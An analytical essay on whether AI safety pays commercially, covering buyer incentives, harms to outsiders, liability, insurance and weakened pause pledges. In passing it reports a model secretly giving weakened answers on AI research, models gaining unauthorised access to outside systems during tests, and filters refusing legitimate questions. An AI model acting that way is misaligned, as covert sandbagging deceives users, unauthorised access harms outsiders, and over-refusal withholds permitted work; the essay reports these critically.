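Under most of the other measures, no money goes to a safer vendor. A company that pays an engineer to check an agent's work still pays its AI vendor the same amount, and may even have less reason to buy from a safer one. In the earlier example, vendor X's agents do something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and vendor Y's do so three times. Suppose each failure costs the buyer $5,000, and the buyer runs 100,000 tasks a year.

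| | Failures with X | Failures with Y | Extra yearly cost of Y's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 30 | $100,000 |
| Review catches 90% | 1 | 3 | $10,000 |
| Review catches 30% | 7 | 21 | $70,000 |

Suppose vendor X's agent would cause 10 failures and vendor Y's would cause 30, but Y's is $40,000 a year cheaper. The buyer should choose X without review, and Y with a review that catches 90% of failures. The manager can then buy the riskier model in good conscience and may be right to, since only 3 failures get through instead of 10. But the reviewers look for errors that would hurt their employer. If they don't notice harm to outsiders, choosing Y triples that harm. A customer's reviewers also couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it began inside OpenAI's own tests. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies buy riskier models because they trust their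 own controls.

Vendors can gain from providing the controls. Anthropic charges nothing for its new safeguards, but they may bring in work it would otherwise lose. One customer quoted in its announcement said the safeguards would let the firm use AI in regulated, highly sensitive areas where it couldn't before. OpenAI charges 10% more on its newer models to keep data in a region the customer chooses. Both arrangements reward vendors for data security rather than for better-behaved models or careful testing.

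### Claimed and actual controls

The case for looking beyond vendor choice is much weaker if companies barely apply the controls they have adopted. In the example, a buyer that chooses Y expecting its own review to catch 90% of failures would suffer 21 failures a year if the review caught only 30%. It would have had 10 with X and no review at all. A company whose engineers spend 30 seconds reviewing each change would give VentureBeat the same answer about human approval as one whose engineers spend six minutes, though its reviews would cost a twelfth as much.

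Several surveys included both a general question about control and a more specific one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on answers that 228 IT and security professionals gave in January, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) cites a report on AI risk by the security company ArmorCode.

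| Source | General claim | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zorz | 84% can see how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 57% have moderate or high confidence in how they limit agents' identities | 22% apply access rules to agents very consistently |
| ArmorCode, cited by Cross | 86% have a complete inventory of their AI | 59% have AI running that nobody governs |

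At least 35% of the respondents in Zorz's survey must have claimed to see what their AI accesses without being able to audit everything it does. Both can be true, because a company can know which databases an agent opens without recording each action. A company could also have a complete inventory of its AI, including systems that nobody governs. These gaps show that companies have less control than their general answers suggest, but not that respondents lied.

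Other answers are harder to excuse. In Zorz's survey, 62% of respondents agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most thought limiting an agent's access mattered more than predicting every threat, but when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what agents may do, the least popular option. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 74% of respondents thought agents often receive more access than they need.

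The controls that companies enforce can leave large gaps. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* reports that two-thirds of companies enforce limits on agents' permissions while the agents run, but only about a fifth isolate their riskiest agents. Agents share login credentials at nearly two-thirds of companies. When two agents use one login, each can do whatever the other can, and the records may not show which one acted.

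All these figures come from managers' answers. None of the surveys included an inspection of the companies' systems, and the answers leave out much of what employees do with unapproved tools.

Companies probably enforce controls best when one department can impose them in a single step. A bank's lawyers can refuse a contract that doesn't include zero data retention, and Microsoft could simply not give its staff access to Fable 5. But someone has to review an agent's permissions every time it gets a new task, and that person usually wants the task finished. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do.

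## What safety is worth commercially

A vendor could earn money from being safer even if companies chose among the vendors on their shortlists purely on capability and price. Some of that money depends on getting onto the shortlist, and some doesn't depend on customers' choices at all. Both sources of income count against the conclusion that safety has little commercial value.

### Four ways safety can pay a vendor

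A safer vendor may be able to charge a higher price, qualify for deals in which the buyer sets a minimum safety standard, keep customers who would otherwise leave, and avoid losses of its own, such as legal claims and the cost of investigating an incident. People who say that nobody pays for safety usually mean that buyers won't pay a higher price for it.

A hypothetical vendor has $100 million in yearly revenue and keeps half of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers. It is considering a safety programme that costs $8 million a year.

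| Source of value | Assumption | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | No customer pays any more | $0 |
| Admission to deals | $12 million in sales to buyers who would otherwise reject the vendor | $6 million |
| Customers who stay | 1% of revenue stays instead of leaving | $0.5 million |
| Losses avoided | The yearly chance of a $200 million loss falls by one percentage point | $2 million |

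The programme brings in $8.5 million, so it pays for itself even though no customer pays extra for safety. The numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if the vendor already met those buyers' minimum without the programme. The $6 million would then no longer count as a gain from the programme, and the vendor would lose $5.5 million a year. A vendor gains access to such buyers by meeting their minimum, and exceeding it brings no further access.

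We therefore can't infer much about the other sources of value from weak evidence of a price premium. When every vendor under consideration meets the minimum safety requirements, competition pushes the premium for meeting them towards zero. Airlines don't charge extra for having an operating licence, for example, even though they couldn't sell flights without one.

The clearest example of a higher price for safety is OpenAI's 10% surcharge for keeping data in a region the customer chooses, which pays for data security. Anthropic has charged more per token than OpenAI and still led in adoption, but programmers also liked its models best, so nobody can say how much of the price difference customers paid for trust. No one seems to have published a measurement of what companies pay for better safety practices from vendors.

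Inter Capital, an investment firm, claims that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and health care, where buyers screen vendors for governance. Other evidence casts doubt on this. OpenAI was ahead in health care in Ramp's figures for March 2026, and the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The businesses that declined Fable 5 because of its retention rule are better evidence that screening can rule a vendor out, though their objection concerned data security.

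About 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a security officer at any one of them vetoed Claude, the lost revenue would exceed the salaries of many safety researchers.

Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. This figure can't measure how much safety helps keep customers, because at least 800 of those percentage points came from customers buying more, probably in large part for coding.

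Avoided losses are the hardest of the four to observe because they didn't happen. The computing time OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in was worth at most $15 million, which is small next to OpenAI's revenue. Claims from victims could cost a vendor far more, but that depends on the law as well as the harm.

### Why even a careful buyer underpays

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI vendors whose models do the job equally well. The riskier vendor would save it $400,000 a year but would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious incident, such as a hijacked agent sending malicious code to the company's suppliers. The company knows these numbers and takes them seriously. An incident would cost the company $5 million and society as a whole $50 million, including the company's loss.

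| Whose costs | Cost of an incident | Expected yearly cost of the added risk | Saving minus expected cost | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's | $5 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | 8% |
| Society's, including the buyer's | $50 million | $1 million | −$600,000 | 0.8% |

The riskier vendor is the better buy for the company, which gains $300,000 on balance. Society loses $600,000 on balance because people outside the company bear an expected cost of $900,000. The break-even added risk is the saving divided by the cost of an incident, which gives 8 percentage points if only the company's costs count and 0.8 if everyone's do. Between those two figures, a sensible buyer will choose a vendor that leaves society worse off.

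This buyer would pay at most $100,000 a year extra for the safer vendor, a tenth of what the added safety is worth to everyone combined. The other nine-tenths comes from preventing harm to others, which saves the buyer nothing. Better information wouldn't raise the amount the buyer would pay, because the buyer already knows the odds.

The gap is even wider for some harms. If a stranger uses the vendor's model to plan a cyberattack on someone else, the buyer bears almost none of the harm, so even a small saving makes the riskier vendor the better buy.

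Real buyers may give safety somewhat more weight than the buyer in this example. A small firm that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss has good reason to pay more than $100,000 to avoid the risk. Some managers also care about harm to outsiders. But to prefer the safer vendor in this example, a buyer would have to count each dollar of that harm as at least 33 cents of harm to itself.

### A market for lemons

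Few buyers of AI know the odds as well as the company in the example. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can damage a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", will offer only what an average car is worth. Many owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer still less, until, in the worst case, only lemons are left.

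Suppose buyers would pay $100,000 a year more for an AI vendor they knew was careful than for one they knew was careless, and that being careful costs a vendor $60,000 per customer. A careful vendor's sale would then create $40,000 more value than a careless vendor's, which the buyer and vendor could share. But buyers can't tell which vendors are careful. If half of them are, a buyer will pay any vendor $50,000 more than it would pay one it knew was careless. That premium leaves a careful vendor $10,000 short of the cost of its safety work, while a careless vendor keeps the full $50,000. Vendors therefore cut back on safety, buyers come to expect less of it, and the premium shrinks until neither the safety work nor the premium is left.

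By this account, buyers can strongly want safety even when its market price is low. The buyers in the example would happily pay for a careful vendor, but they can't tell which vendors are careful, so the careful ones don't receive that money. An economist who looked only at these buyers' purchases would wrongly conclude that they didn't value safety.

Akerlof's model is too pessimistic for some AI purchases. Akerlof himself noted that guarantees, brand names and licences help buyers tell good products from bad. AI vendors have well-known brands and sell to the same customers repeatedly, so a vendor that skimps on safety risks future sales. Customers can also write data-security terms into a contract. But failures hurt a vendor's reputation only if customers notice them and can trace them to the vendor, and short trials usually miss a model's rare failures.

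The Future of Life Institute concluded that AI companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their safety practices. It found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that diverged from how their companies behaved commercially and in politics. A buyer who has learned to distrust such statements will also distrust the commitments a careful vendor publishes.

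### What evaluation, liability and insurance would change

Outside evaluation addresses the lemons problem by letting buyers recognise careful vendors. In the lemons example, a trusted evaluator would allow a careful vendor to collect the full $100,000 for work that cost $60,000. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to make developers' safety practices visible and comparable, so that reputational pressure offsets the competitive pressure to put profit first.

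However, the index relies largely on developers' own disclosures. Four of the nine developers didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and none of the four scored above D−. Their silence should worry a buyer, since a vendor with good practices has good reason to describe them. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal records could say more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and covers how to select the reviewers.

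But evaluation would not change the decision of the buyer who can save $400,000 by accepting two points of added risk, because that buyer already knows the risk and still prefers the riskier vendor.

Liability could lead the company to choose the safer vendor. If courts made the company compensate outsiders in full, an incident would cost it $50 million, and the added risk would outweigh the savings from the riskier vendor. If it had to pay only a third of the outsiders' $45 million, an incident would cost it $20 million in all, and two points of added risk would cost $400,000 a year, exactly as much as it saves. Any larger share would make the safer vendor the better buy. Lawmakers could also make the vendor liable. The riskier vendor would then expect $900,000 a year in extra claims for each such customer, and passing that cost on would wipe out its price advantage.

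Victims would still have to discover the harm, trace it to the model and prove their case. Companies also can't pay out more than they own. If the buyer had only $15 million in assets, an incident could cost it no more than that. Its expected loss would then be at most $300,000 a year, so it would still choose the riskier vendor.

Insurance turns a risk into an annual cost. An insurer that covered the buyer's own losses, and knew the odds, would charge about $100,000 more a year if the buyer used the riskier vendor. The buyer would still save $300,000, but a manager who tends to ignore distant harms would see the cost in this year's budget. Insurance would have a larger effect if combined with full liability, because the extra premium would be about $1 million. The insurer would also have a financial reason to find out which vendors are careful, and would probably pay for better evaluations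 than a single customer could afford.

However, insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and frontier models are too new to have many. The largest harms may be uninsurable. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the developer nor its insurers could pay for one, they have too little reason to prevent it, even if the courts worked perfectly. This is the strongest argument for safety rules that apply before an incident happens.

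### Does safety sell?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued at a WIRED event in December 2025 that safety has commercial value. She said that customers want models that are reliable and safe as well as capable, and that nobody asks for a less safe product. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests.

Her fellow co-founder Jared Kaplan has described the opposite pressure. He told Time that Anthropic had dropped a safety pledge because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to grade developers for the Future of Life Institute, says that the race for capability has become more extreme and that developers now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

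Amodei and Kaplan can both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | What the customer gains | What the customer gives up | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against errors and hijacking | A model that needs less checking | Very little | People the errors would have hurt |
| Filters on biology and cybersecurity questions | Very little | Some legitimate answers | Possible victims of an attack |
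| Keeping customers' text to detect misuse | Warning of a stolen account | Privacy | Possible victims of an attack |
| Offering a model only to vetted users | Nothing, unless it passes the vetting | Use of the model | Possible victims of an attack |
| Pausing development until safeguards are ready | Perhaps a safer model later | Earlier use of a stronger model | Potentially everyone |

Training agents to avoid errors and resist hijacking improves the product. If an engineer's time reviewing an agent's work costs $6,000 a month, and a more reliable agent halves that time, the buyer saves $3,000 a month and should be willing to pay for the improvement. The buyer will probably describe the agent as better rather than safer, so sales that depend partly on safety work appear in market data as a preference for capability. Safety researchers also helped develop the training of models on people's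 ratings of their answers, which is part of what made chatbots useful enough to sell.

The other measures in the table mostly protect outsiders, at the customer's expense. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told Axios that companies can build in the safety controls their situation requires. Companies probably will build controls against leaks and wrong answers, but they have little reason to spend money on a filter that stops other people from using the same model to attack a hospital.

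### Safeguards that annoyed customers

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed some biology and cybersecurity questions to a less powerful model. Customers complained that the filters caught too many legitimate questions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said the filters would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity.

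A filter can intervene less often without protecting people less. Suppose customers ask a million biology questions, ten of them dangerous, and the filter blocks nine of the ten along with 20,000 harmless ones. Cutting interventions by 85% leaves about 3,000. If those still include the nine dangerous questions, customers get about 17,000 more answers and outsiders are as well protected as before. If Anthropic had simply made the filter less sensitive, it might block only six of the ten.

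Anthropic says it improved its biology filter itself by consulting experts, rewriting the rules the filter learns from to describe benign uses in detail, and retraining it. It then verified that the new version still generally reacted to harmful questions and to research with both good and bad uses. "Generally" leaves room for some extra misses, and Anthropic was judging its own work. Still, customers' complaints may have pushed it towards a safeguard that disrupts them less, which is better than removing the safeguard.

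Another safeguard in Fable 5 upset users because Anthropic had hidden it. Fortune (2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to certain questions about AI research without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who by September was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the safeguard "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic quickly changed it so that the model either refuses or passes the question to a less capable model, and tells the user in both cases.

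The restriction on AI research stayed in place but was no longer secret. While it was secret, users had reason to doubt every answer about AI research, because they couldn't tell whether a poor answer was the best the model could give. Buyers accept visible limits more easily because they can plan around them.

At about the same time, OpenAI risked inconveniencing its customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company warned that safeguards on its new Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. At first, only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's adoption share still rose by about a percentage point in September, the month it released Astra. A vendor with a strong enough model can apparently impose safeguards that customers dislike, at least for a while.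 OpenAI also had audiences besides its customers. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments that their models were safe.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty allows them to spend money on protecting outsiders even if customers never pay it back, in which case shareholders bear the cost.

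Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic also states in the filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. This dependence puts capability at the centre of the business, which fits what coding customers did. Anthropic admits that it could also conflict with safety, because its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them.

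The filing presents safety as a possible cost in several places. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns its dispute with the Pentagon could seriously damage its reputation however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. A divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute arose because Anthropic kept limits on military use, so the company is warning investors that a safety limit may lose it sales. The filing also discusses the problems with Fable's data retention. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) cites these problems, unpopular Opus models and strong competition from Astra to explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

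A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment that added a warning that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. According to Rijo, meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

These passages are weak evidence of how much safety costs Anthropic. Lawyers put almost anything that could go wrong into an S-1, because a company can be sued over a risk it left out. The warnings show that Anthropic considers these costs possible, not that it expects them to be large. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to see heavy spending on safety as a drawback.

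The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it covers little of the risk to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The filing does include some harm to outsiders. Mills notes that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had reached an individual's personal information. But a prospectus is meant to tell investors what such an incident could cost Anthropic. Harm to that individual affects the figure only if the person sues, a regulator acts or customers are put off. Like the buyer in the $400,000 example, investors can therefore overlook harm that falls only on other people.

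### The weakened pledges

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such a pause would cost much more than a filter. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a more flexible one. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

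The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. The criticism is no surprise, since the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and several members of its panel share its concerns, but the change at Anthropic isn't in dispute.

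Anthropic explained the change by pointing to its competitors. It argued in its policy document that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers could no longer contribute through their own safety research. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The Future of Life Institute also found that some of the developers had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

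There is no public evidence that customers asked any of the four developers to weaken a pledge. Customers did complain about refusals and data retention, and Anthropic responded to both, but those issues affected customers' daily work, unlike a promise to pause in the future.

Customers may still have mattered indirectly. If a pause let a competitor's stronger model take a tenth of Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion even if no customer had mentioned the pledge. Competitors that keep advancing during a pause are a commercial threat mainly because customers will switch to them. The threat would be smaller if enough customers waited for a vendor that paused, or refused to buy from one that should have paused. A developer that paused could also lose investors, staff and influence over how others build AI, so customers' readiness to switch can't be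 the whole explanation.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If the pledge was marketing, dropping it did no visible harm to Anthropic's business. The company's adoption share rose about six points the following month, although its coding products were growing so fast that they could have hidden a small loss. Anthropic may also have kept most of its reputation for safety without the pledge, since few buyers are likely to have read either version of the policy.

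Developers' sales records would be better evidence of what customers wanted. Sales teams commonly note why they lost a deal, so Anthropic could count how many lost customers mentioned refusals, data retention, a stronger competing model or its safety policy, before and after February. If many mentioned a stronger competing model and almost none mentioned the policy, customers influenced the pledge indirectly, through the sales Anthropic would have lost during a pause.
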